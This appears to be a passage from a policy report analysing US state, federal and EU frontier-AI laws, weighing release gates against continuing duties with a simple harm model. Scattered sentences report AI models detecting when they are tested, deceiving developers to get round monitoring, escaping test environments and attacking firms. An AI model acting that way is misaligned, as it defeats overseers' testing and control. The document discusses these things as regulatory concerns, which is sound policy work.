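A draft Senate bill would write the government's ad hoc power over model releases into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill's terms. The report relied partly on Senate aides because the negotiators had not published a text. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

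This would provide the appeal that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked. It would not necessarily create a licence, since developers might be free to launch a model unless the government objected. Much depends on how much power the government would have and on who would run the safety tests, which the negotiators were still disputing. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

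The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, it could remove some or all of the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Congress would then be replacing continuing duties with a review that models must pass before release, the opposite of what California and New York did.

By the end of September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the two parties did not yet agree on a bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee could consider one only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. The power to block a model is therefore still a proposal, and the state laws remain in force.

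### Release gates beside continuing duties

A developer of a model with strong hacking abilities now has to deal with both the federal and state systems. Suppose the developer takes part in the federal framework in spring 2027. Giving officials the model only to test should not count as deployment under state law, but giving it to a bank for everyday security work probably does. The developer would then have to publish its transparency report when the bank gets the model, before the general public could use it. After the public launch, the federal review might be over, but the developer would still have to report incidents and follow its own safety framework.

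Passing a federal test would not satisfy SB 53, and even perfect compliance with SB 53 would not have given Anthropic a defence against Lutnick's letter.

The United States therefore now has both release gates and continuing duties. California and New York dropped release bans in favour of disclosure and reporting, but their choice did not bind the federal government, which then began to control a few releases itself. It did so with less explanation and a weaker legal basis than the licensing schemes Congress considered in 2023 would have required. The EU already combined continuing duties with the code's self-applied gate and the Commission's power to withdraw models.

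## Did capability surprise cause the change?

In 2026 Mythos surprised US federal officials by proving unusually good at hacking, and they moved towards release gates and began to hold models back. If capability surprise also explains the state laws and the EU code, it must have pushed legislators towards continuing duties instead. The revised surprise argument could explain why, since it implies that a model's abilities keep changing after any test at launch.

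Whether capability surprise caused the change depends on what legislators knew, when they knew it and what they then changed. Even an argument that appears in every official document made no difference if the same law would have passed without it. At least four explanations other than the revised surprise argument could account for the change, and the evidence for each would be different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it were right |
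|---|---|
| Revised surprise argument | Legislators turn against release gates after reasoning models appear in September 2024, and give later improvements to models as a reason |
| Industry opposition | Provisions disappear soon after companies object to them, whatever is happening in AI research |
| Gathering evidence first | Officials admit that they know too little to set a standard, and keep the duties that produce information |
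| Limited state expertise | Legislators avoid tasks that need government testers or rule-writers |
| Uniform rules | One state copies another's text, especially when federal preemption (federal law overriding state law) looks likely |

Audits help distinguish these explanations. They produce evidence, so a legislature that mainly wanted evidence would keep them, while one that was giving way to companies might not. The release bans also help, because developers would have applied them to themselves, which made a shortage of government experts a weak reason to drop them.

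### The working group's report

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Newsom did not mention reasoning models in his veto message. Scott Wiener's bill already combined a release ban with a requirement that developers explain how their tests allowed for changes to a model after training.

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published its conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report is the best place to look for the influence of capability surprise on SB 53, because Wiener based the bill on it.

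The report has a section on what had changed since the veto. Models had improved quickly, largely because developers had learned to use more computing power while a model answers, as in o1, its successor o3 and DeepSeek's R1. AI agents had become more capable too. The report describes "concerning capability jumps" in companies' own accounts of their models. Google, for example, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The report also cites a separate finding that o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test might understate the danger.

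The revised surprise argument relies on these facts, but Bommasani and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from them. They cited the shift towards computing at the time of use as one reason not to rely on training compute alone when deciding which developers a law should cover, but did not argue that it made release gates unsuitable. They took no position on any particular bill, and one of their examples of good regulation was the US pesticide system, which combines safety studies and registration with later re-evaluation.

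The working group's case for transparency rested mostly on history. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was harmful and paid for research that cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. In both cases the companies knew more about the danger than the government did, and the working group feared that the same could happen with AI developers. On an index it cited, major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks. Its proposed remedy, "trust but verify", was to use the companies' expertise but have outsiders check their claims, which would be sensible even if no model ever changed after release.

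The authors wanted laws that would generate evidence through public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of harmful events. They hoped this would ease the evidence dilemma of whether to act early or wait for more evidence.

Surprise did matter to the case for incident reporting, because reporting can reveal new kinds of harm that officials haven't listed beforehand. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the reporting criteria to be broad enough for unforeseen risks, but advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones.

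Comparing the report's draft with its later version provides a small test. The draft, published in March 2025, already covered transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblowers and incident reporting. The later version added several paragraphs of new evidence on frontier risks but kept the same tools. The capability jumps of that spring therefore strengthened the case for acting without changing what the group proposed. But the draft came out six months after o1, so reasoning models could have influenced it from the start.

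### SB 53 from January to September 2025

The California Legislature's text of the bill that Wiener introduced on 7 January 2025 contains no duties. It declares an intention to create safeguards, which might include the working group's findings. The group had not yet published a draft, so Wiener had linked the bill to its advice before knowing what that advice would be.

At the end of February, Wiener wrote whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster into the bill. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, some safety advocates were disappointed that the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements. The state Senate passed this narrow bill 37 to 0.

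The main expansion came on 9 July, three weeks after the final report. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced new duties to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. Wiener credited the working group and quoted its passage on capability jumps. The announcement also gave other reasons: companies had already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and a law would hold them all to the same rules. The US Senate had also just voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill.

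Wiener was certainly worried about new capabilities when he wrote the 2025 disclosure law, but he had been just as worried in 2024 when he wrote SB 1047, which contained a release ban. So his concern can't explain the difference between the two measures.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened SB 53 on 16 July. It proposed yearly audits, delayed until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, and required companies to disclose their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The July text would also have required a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to explain its decision publicly. This was the closest SB 53 came to a release gate, although the company could still have released the model.

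By September, legislators had cut much of this. The same California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts and said they were meant to address "opposition concerns". Legislators dropped the audits, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential instead of public.

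They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which mattered in July 2026. Under the earlier text, a model that deceived its developer to get round monitoring was reportable whether or not it had shown "materially increased catastrophic risk". The narrower definition added that condition, which was the hardest one to apply to the Hugging Face breach. The earlier text also covered any theft of model weights and any loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. Under that text, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report.

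Some of these cuts went against the working group's advice. In its report, the group called outside risk assessment "essential", but legislators removed the audits. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, although the group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general size. Narrowing the list of incidents was easier to reconcile with the group's advice to start small. A legislature that cared only about evidence would probably have kept the audits, so industry opposition better explains their removal.

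Both sides used the report. Anthropic supported SB 53 as an application of "trust but verify", and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which wanted amendments, quoted the report's warning about thresholds to the legislature and argued that small developers could build dangerous models too. They also pointed out that other companies routinely fine-tune models in ways that may increase risk, which is a premise of the revised surprise argument. But they concluded that the original developer should not be responsible for a model that someone else had substantially changed. So the premise could support lighter duties for developers as easily as continuing ones.

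Legislators did not give these groups everything they asked for. For instance, the groups asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty and did not get it.

Doubts about the state's expertise played a smaller part in the change. People who commented on the working group's draft doubted that California had enough technical staff to regulate AI, and the delay to the audits shows that legislators considered whether qualified auditors existed. But SB 1047 had left the decision on release to the developer, so its ban would not have required the state to test every model. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered, but the committee attributed this to opposition as well.

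The final bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so the added duties had reduced its support somewhat. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* still described it as enacting the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September, arguing that it protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive.

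In AGORA's copy of SB 53's findings, legislators do cite the working group's report and hearing testimony as evidence of advances in capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk. But the committee's analyses in July and September both attributed AI progress mostly to scaling, meaning more resources for training. A year after o1, the staff who explained the bill to legislators were still giving an explanation closer to the original surprise argument.

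The release ban was in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. No version of SB 53 contained such a ban, so the lobbying of summer 2025 cannot have removed it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation should follow evidence about AI's capabilities. Large developers, including OpenAI, had also campaigned against the bill. His view of the evidence, the developers' opposition, or both may have led to the veto.

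### New York copies California

New York is a clearer test because its legislature had passed a release ban, which Governor Hochul removed when she aligned the RAISE Act with California's law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that she sent the rewrite back to the legislature on Tuesday, 9 December. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the rewrite was not a response to the signed order.

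The threat of an order could still have influenced Hochul. Trump had announced the planned order by 8 December, when the RAISE Act's two sponsors responded in *Trump’s Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025). Congress had also considered blocking state AI laws twice that year, in the budget bill and then in the annual defence bill.

| Date in December 2025 | Event |
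|---|---|
| By 8 December | Trump announces a coming order against state AI laws |
| 9 December | Hochul proposes to replace the RAISE Act with text close to SB 53 |
| 11 December | Trump signs the order |
| 19 December | Hochul signs the original Act after agreeing amendments with legislators |

The executive order could not repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. It also put some federal broadband funding at risk for states with such laws. Compulsory disclosure was one of the order's targets, so copying California would not have protected New York from these measures. Copying California did, however, weaken the complaint that each state was making up its own rules.

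The text is strong evidence that a wish for uniformity caused the change. Hochul replaced the whole bill with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. Issie Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, noted that large developers already had to obey those rules in California, so New York's version would add little except a second attorney general who could enforce them. When Hochul signed the Act, Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

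Industry pressure was also heavy. Dayen, executive editor of the progressive magazine The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. That week, a super PAC funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement against Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources suspected that the advertisement had scared Hochul.

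Money came from both sides, though. Bores had held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul, whose spokesperson denied that donations affected decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said that the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC wanted, and that the group had preferred parts of the original RAISE Act. If Hochul had only been doing what the local industry asked, the rewrite would have kept those parts. Copying a finished law better explains why the rewrite dropped them.

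The bargaining afterwards supports the same conclusion. Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused the California text (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days, and a new supervising office. They did not win back the ban on unsafe releases (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). The new office also counts against the idea that a lack of expertise drove the changes, since New York created more capacity than California had.

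*New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hochul signed only eight days after the federal order. Hochul presented this as standing up to Washington, and her office said it filled a gap left by the federal government. Nobody in these public statements or in the press reports on the rewrite defended dropping the ban on the grounds that models change after release. New York has continuing duties mainly because California already had them, so any influence that capability surprise had on New York probably came through California.

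### The EU decided before o1

EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. When OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, the Act's requirements for continuing risk assessment and incident reports were already law. Reasoning models therefore cannot have led the EU to adopt them.

However, the revised surprise argument is older than reasoning models, and part of it may have influenced the Act. EU legislators wrote in the preamble that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life and depend partly on its autonomy and access to tools. The Act's criteria for designating a model also mention tools. But EU product law often requires companies to monitor goods, such as medical devices, after selling them, so legislators could have included continuing duties out of habit, without any theory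 of how AI models improve.

Other explanations fit parts of the EU's approach. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, and European developers such as Mistral also argued against strict rules. They got some of what they wanted, since the Act's basic duties are binding but a voluntary code fills in the detail. The Act also lets providers rely on the code until official European standards exist, which fits the idea that nobody yet knew enough to write those standards.

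Reasoning models could have influenced the code. Its drafters published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and finished in July 2025. All of these versions came after o1, so comparing them cannot show what the code would have contained without o1. The Act is a better baseline because legislators finished it before o1 appeared.

Unlike the Act, the final code treats using more computing per answer as a possible reason for a new assessment. This provision fits reasoning models well, and o1 and its successors quite likely prompted it, though researchers knew before o1 that letting a model work for longer could improve its answers.

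The idea behind the code's repeated risk assessments goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper whose first author later helped lead the drafting. The idea therefore predates o1, although reasoning models probably made it more persuasive.

The drafters also kept testing before release as a condition that developers apply to themselves. They would probably not have done so if reasoning models had convinced them that such testing was pointless.

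### How strong is the evidence?

In the table, "strong" means the timing fits and the documents connect the explanation to a particular change. "Moderate" means the timing fits but the connection is indirect. "Weak" means the explanation is plausible or people cited it, but there is little sign that it altered a provision.

| Explanation | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised surprise argument | Weak: Wiener and the working group cited new capabilities, but not as a reason to abandon release gates | None found | Weak for the Act's duties; moderate for the code's provision on computing per answer |
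| Industry opposition | Strong for the cuts of September 2025; moderate for the loss of the release ban | Moderate: heavy lobbying, but the rewrite went beyond some of its requests | Moderate for leaving detail to a voluntary code |
| Gathering evidence first | Strong for choosing disclosure and reporting; weak for dropping audits | Weak: came with California's text | Moderate for leaving detail to a code until standards exist |
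| Limited state expertise | Weak | Weak: the state created a new office | Weak |
| Uniform rules | Weak: the main expansion followed the defeat of a federal ban on state laws | Strong | Does not apply to US preemption |

The revised surprise argument does worst on the change that matters most here, the loss of the release bans.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

One objection is that legislators rarely record their real reasons. A committee analysis gives the reasons that staff are willing to print, and a governor's statement is written to persuade. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that Wiener could not remember the details of the late changes to SB 53 when the newsroom asked about them, and that a spokesperson would not name the people and groups involved. Newsom or Hochul might have heard in private,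 and believed, that reasoning models had made release tests unreliable.

This is a good reason not to treat silence as proof. It applies equally to lobbying, much of which also happens in private, so the "moderate" grades for industry opposition could be too low.

The dates are evidence that does not depend on anyone's honesty. The EU adopted its continuing duties before o1 existed. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, nine months after the o1 preview, and the EU code followed with a release condition a month later. The legislators and the code's drafters therefore chose release gates after having time to learn about reasoning models. If the revised surprise argument changed a governor's mind, something else must explain why it did not persuade them.

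## Do continuing duties suit the surprise argument?

Capability surprise had little to do with how the state laws and the EU's AI Act came about, but it could still be a good reason to keep them. However, the claim that a model can become more dangerous after its release does not by itself show that continuing duties are better than release gates. That conclusion needs another premise, which the revised surprise argument does not include.

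### The missing premise

Written out, the reasoning goes:

1. A model can gain dangerous abilities after its release.
2. A test before release cannot find an ability that the model does not yet have.
3. Continuing duties still apply when such an ability appears.
4. Legislators should therefore choose continuing duties instead of release gates.

The first three steps are reasonable, but they equally support having both a release gate and continuing duties. A car's brakes can wear out after it leaves the factory, which is a good reason for yearly inspections but not for ending brake tests on new cars. The fourth step follows only if, once continuing duties are in place, a release gate would prevent too little harm to be worthwhile. That may be true, but it depends on how often tests work, how bad the harm is and how much is lost through delay.

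The reasoning also relies on a gate being a single test, but a licence can require a new decision whenever the product changes. In the United States, a company that makes a major change to how it manufactures an approved medicine must get the change approved before it sells the new batches. Under the EU code's self-applied gate, an AI provider that deliberately makes a model much more capable must likewise reassess it before releasing the change. Surprise is therefore a reason not to rely on one test, whoever runs it, but a much weaker reason to reject gates in general.

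Renewal, though, works only when somebody makes a change and the law can require them to wait. If a customer builds a scaffold around the hacking model, the developer has changed nothing and has no reason to apply for a new licence. Licences could expire every six months, but a scaffold that appeared the day after a renewal might then go unexamined for half a year. A developer with a duty to watch for such improvements could catch it sooner.

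Models that a company uses only internally pose a different problem. The ability may be present from the start, but the company can use it long before any release, so release approval comes too late. A licence to develop or use a model, which *Frontier AI Regulation* considered in 2023, would come early enough.

### How much a model can gain

If improvements after release were always small, a careful test before release would stay accurate for years. The review of 16 methods found that the typical method improved a model about as much as using five times the pretraining compute would. That review predates reasoning models. Two experiments from early 2025 found large gains in mathematics.

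DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (2025) describes training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones, without first showing it worked examples. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. With no further training, the model scored 86.7 percent when the researchers let it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.

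DeepSeek published V3's parameters in late December 2024 and released R1, which was built on V3, less than a month later. A regulator who had tested V3 at its release would have had an accurate result for only a few weeks.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, showed how little an outsider needs to improve a released model. They fine-tuned a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems with written reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On 30 contest questions, the original model got 8 right and the fine-tuned one got 15. The fine-tuned model got 17 when the researchers made it think for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to finish.

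With only 30 questions, two more correct answers could easily be luck, but a rise from 8 to 15 is less likely to be. Part of that gain came from a stronger model's reasoning, so the experiment does not show that outsiders can push a model past the frontier. Contest mathematics also suits these methods unusually well, because a computer can check every answer. The same is true of some hacking tasks, where a computer can check whether a program got into a network. A computer cannot check in this way whether someone has grown a dangerous pathogen, and growing one takes laboratory skills that extra reasoning does not provide.

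There is at least a demonstration for hacking. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes work at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that could change its strategy as it spread between devices. The demonstration does not show how much the surrounding software added to the models' abilities, but it does show that people can turn ordinary downloadable models into something their developers did not offer.

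Some researchers expect fewer surprises because AI abilities improve along steady trends. Bommasani and colleagues report, for example, that OpenAI predicted in April 2025 that its models would soon be able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

### Four sources of surprise

The laws apply differently depending on where a new ability comes from. The table groups the three state laws because their duties are very similar, although New York's and Illinois's do not apply until January 2027. It leaves out the federal government, which has restricted models without publishing the rules it would follow in future cases.

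| Source of the ability | Law | Duty that responds | When an authority learns | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training by the developer | State laws | New transparency report, if the model is substantially modified | At release, if it reads the developer's website | Sue over a missing or false report, or a breach of the framework |
| | EU code | Full reassessment before release, if the change is material | Normally within five business days of the updated report's approval | Demand records, test the model, restrict or recall it |
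| More reasoning at the time of use | State laws | The same report, but the developer may say the model is unmodified | Possibly never | Sue if the framework treated the change as a modification |
| | EU code | Full reassessment, before release if the provider makes the change | As for post-training | As for post-training |
| Scaffolding by outsiders | State laws | No specific duty until a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery in California, or 72 hours in New York | Review the report and pass it on |
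| | EU code | Monitoring, then reassessment within a reasonable time | After the provider notices and updates its report | As for post-training |
| Internal deployment | State laws | Regular summaries of risk assessments | Every three months by default | Sue over a missing summary or a breach of the framework |
| | EU code | Risk assessment throughout development; incident reports | By launch, or within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's role in a serious incident | Disputed until the model is on the market |

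State law does little about scaffolding built by outsiders, which is also the source of surprise that a renewed gate would have most trouble catching. Suppose a customer publishes a free tool in June that lets the hacking model break into nine out of ten practice networks, up from six. A Californian developer would not owe a new transparency report, because it has not deployed a new version. Unless its framework promises to monitor such tools, it can wait for an incident before acting. If criminals then use the model for advice, even a successful attack may fall outside the definition of an incident.

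The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, does more to find such tools. It requires providers to search police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to tell users and other companies how to report one. A provider that does this well should hear about the June tool quickly, though it may need weeks to finish a new assessment.

Post-training by the developer is the easiest change to catch before it reaches anyone, because the same company makes the change and decides when to release it. Requiring a new approval before release would work well here. SB 53 instead requires a report (*California § 22757.12*, 2025) and lets large developers set the criteria for when it is due.

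The code also tries to give some warning of surprises. A Model Report must include information about material changes to risk across the field, such as evidence of new ways to improve models' capabilities or a design that uses computing much more efficiently. If the hacking model's developer found that letting its models work for ten hours doubled their success rate, it should tell the AI Office. The state laws do not specifically require such information, though a company might include some of it in a risk summary.

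For internal deployment, the main weakness is the timing of the reports. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Suppose a developer sends California its summary on 31 March, starts using a new model the next day and announces it six weeks later, on 13 May. The next quarterly summary would not be due until the end of June, so the public would hear about the model before the emergency office received a summary of its risks. A duty to report whenever a much more capable model enters internal use would close this gap.

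Arnold and Llerena expect that companies' internal models will usually be more capable than their public ones and will sometimes run with fewer safeguards. They also find it odd that some state laws restrict what officials can share about these models, since the federal government would usually be responsible for acting on a national security risk.

### A simple model of the trade-off

To see when a gate prevents more harm than continuing duties, suppose that a model either is dangerous at release or becomes dangerous later. It does X units of irreversible harm as soon as it is dangerous, then 1 unit a day until someone corrects the problem.

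A release gate stops a share c of these dangerous models before they do any harm. Continuing duties stop none of them, but they shorten the time to correction from 200 days to 40. The expected loss for each dangerous model is then:

- gate alone: (1 − c)(X + 200)
- continuing duties alone: X + 40
- both: (1 − c)(X + 40)

| Immediate harm, X | Duties alone | Gate alone, c = 0.6 | Both, c = 0.6 | Gate alone, c = 0.1 | Both, c = 0.1 |
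|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 16 | 180 | 36 |
| 100 | 140 | 120 | 56 | 270 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 1,040 | 480 | 416 | 1,080 | 936 |
| 2,000 | 2,040 | 880 | 816 | 1,980 | 1,836 |

The gate alone does better than duties alone when X is greater than 160/c − 200, where c is the share of dangerous models the gate catches. X must exceed about 67 if the gate catches 60 percent of them, and 1,400 if it catches only 10 percent.

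Continuing duties reduce only the harm that builds up day by day. If a model mostly helps people commit small frauds, stopping it after 40 days instead of 200 prevents most of the damage, and an approval gate that misses most dangerous models is a poor substitute. If a model helps someone release a pathogen on the day it launches, a quick correction comes too late for the people already infected. In that case, a gate that catches only one such model in ten may save more lives than fast reporting.

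The revised surprise argument is that c is low. Suppose a test finds 60 percent of the dangerous abilities a model has on the day of the test, but only one in six dangerous models is already dangerous at release. The gate then catches 60 percent of that sixth, or 10 percent of all dangerous models.

Suppose that half of the models that become dangerous later do so through the developer's own upgrades. A renewed gate would test those upgrades before release, so it could examine seven of every twelve dangerous models at the right time and catch 35 percent of all dangerous models. The immediate harm at which the gate beats duties alone would fall from 1,400 to about 257. Renewing the gate would therefore restore much of the value it lost to surprise, even with the same test.

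### What the model leaves out

Using both always gives the lowest loss in the table, but only because the figures don't include any loss caused by the gate itself. A real gate delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, and sometimes blocks a safe one by mistake.

Suppose that one release in 50 is or becomes dangerous, and that the gate wrongly holds back five of the other 49. If each mistake loses society 20 units, for example by delaying a medical tool, the false alarms lose 100 units in total. When continuing duties are already in place, adding a gate that catches 60 percent of dangerous models saves 0.6 × (X + 40) units. If X is 100, the gate saves 84 units and is not worth having. If X is 1,000, it saves 624 units and is clearly worth having, even if ordinary delays lose another 100 or 200 units.

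This calculation supplies the missing premise, at least for models whose worst immediate harm is modest. Someone who expects frontier models to cause mostly gradual, correctable harm can reasonably prefer continuing duties alone. The surprise argument is not enough to justify that preference if one expects mass-casualty attacks. One would also have to argue that gates almost never catch anything or are extremely expensive.

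The laws concern very large harms. If much of the damage happens before anyone can respond, X is large in the cases these laws were written for. A cyberattack that spreads slowly through many companies would be an exception.

Another assumption in the model is that continuing duties lead to a correction after 40 days, which requires officials to act on the reports they receive. If they act on only half of the reports, and the other half make no difference, the average time to correction rises to 120 days. A gate that catches 60 percent of dangerous models is then better than duties alone even when there is no immediate harm. For a gate that catches 10 percent, the level of immediate harm above which the gate is better falls from 1,400 to 600.

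No frontier AI law has been in force long enough to show which assumption is more accurate. California's emergency office cannot order a correction, so a faster response there depends on the developer or on another authority with more power. The EU's AI Office can order one but has only a small staff to decide when to do so.

Finally, the model treats the gate and the duties as independent, although each could improve the other. Testers can learn from reports of what went wrong with one AI system what to look for in the next, which raises c over time. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* expects that many governments will want confidence that an AI model has been suitably tested for safety before they allow its deployment. A state can therefore support continuing duties now and use what it learns to design a better gate later.

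### When nobody can recall the model

If a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can switch the model off for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Once it publishes the parameters, other people have copies that it cannot delete, and they can remove the safeguards by further training. A continuing duty may still reveal that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer correct the problem by withdrawing the model.

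Suppose, in the model, that the harm from such a release continues for 1,000 days whatever the developer reports. Continuing duties alone then leave a loss of X + 1,000, and a gate reduces that loss by the share of dangerous models it catches. Leaving costs aside, even a weak gate does better than continuing duties alone. This is the clearest case for a release gate in the debate, and the surprise argument strengthens it, because being able to withdraw a model matters more if outsiders will keep finding ways to improve it.

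Continuing duties still have some use here. If a developer learns that its downloadable model can exploit a certain flaw, a quick warning lets hospitals and banks fix the flaw, which reduces the daily harm even though the model stays in circulation. But the developer may never find out, because it does not see what people do with copies on their own machines. This is why Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to extend beyond frontier developers to downloadable models and the agent tools that other people build.

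Requiring approval before a developer publishes a model's parameters also has unusually large drawbacks. Researchers use these models to study safety, and small companies adapt them because they cannot afford to train their own. A requirement in California or the EU would not stop anyone from downloading a similar model that a developer elsewhere had already published. It would do the most good for a model clearly more dangerous than anything already available, because releasing that model would add a new danger and could not be undone.

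The EU code suggests a compromise that combines a release gate with monitoring. It lists gradual access as a possible safeguard, including not publishing a model's parameters at first. The developer of the hacking model could sell supervised access for six months, watch what customers achieve with their scaffolds, and then decide whether to publish the parameters. Monitoring would provide better evidence for that decision, and withholding the parameters in the meantime would keep recall possible.

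Theft can also make a model impossible to recall. A continuing duty to secure the model can prevent this irreversible harm, and the EU code requires providers to protect their models against theft. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased parameters and to follow that description, but it sets no minimum standard. A law with strong security requirements and weak reporting requirements might prevent more irreversible harm than one with the reverse.

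### Reports that come too late

Incident reports under the state laws mostly follow an injury, so they cannot prevent the harm that triggers them, but they may prevent later harm. If one company learns how its agents got out of a test environment, other companies can check whether theirs could do the same.

For that to happen, somebody has to investigate and share the findings. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could file a truthful paragraph about an incident and delete the activity logs a month later. The EU code is better on this point because it requires providers to investigate causes and keep their incident records for at least five years. According to the code, they need to track relevant information before an incident because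 it may otherwise disappear.

Even the European rules leave the investigation to the company. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that the rules required neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the firms their agents had attacked, rather than through mandatory reporting.

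The same brief recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of serious cases, specify what data developers must preserve, and have officials check that companies make the fixes they promise. It suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies from some of the consequences of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports. In the model, near-miss reports could prevent some of X, because officials would learn about a dangerous ability before it hurt anyone.

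New York could make some of these changes without a new statute. Under the New York State Senate's text, the supervising office may consider further reporting requirements, such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks directly to the office. The office probably could not add near misses by rule, because the statute itself defines a critical safety incident.

Whether a developer must report still depends on what it notices. New York's 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns facts that give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). That wording makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate, but it doesn't help when nobody is checking the logs.

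### Companies that set their own standards

A developer that writes its own framework can promise little and still comply with it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify even those promises. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If ARI is right, a developer that quietly skips a test may go unpunished for a long time.

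The objection is good, but it concerns who judges the company, and a release check that a company applies to itself has the same weakness. The EU code, for example, lets providers choose how much risk they accept. Illinois's auditors will have no power over releases, but they may catch a broken promise that a company's own release check would miss. A legislature can address the weakness by adding an outside judge to either release checks or continuing duties.

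That judge would need a standard, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers a possible starting point in its list of 65 weighted criteria, which draws on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A regulator could use such a list to set a minimum for frameworks without prescribing every technical test. Some criteria would go out of date as models changed, but an agency could revise them faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

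More paperwork alone would not fix the problem. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly risk summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Unless the emergency office analyses and shares what it receives, an important finding could go unnoticed among routine ones. Officials would probably learn more from a report required when a model's abilities change than from four similar reports a year.

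### False assurance from a passed test

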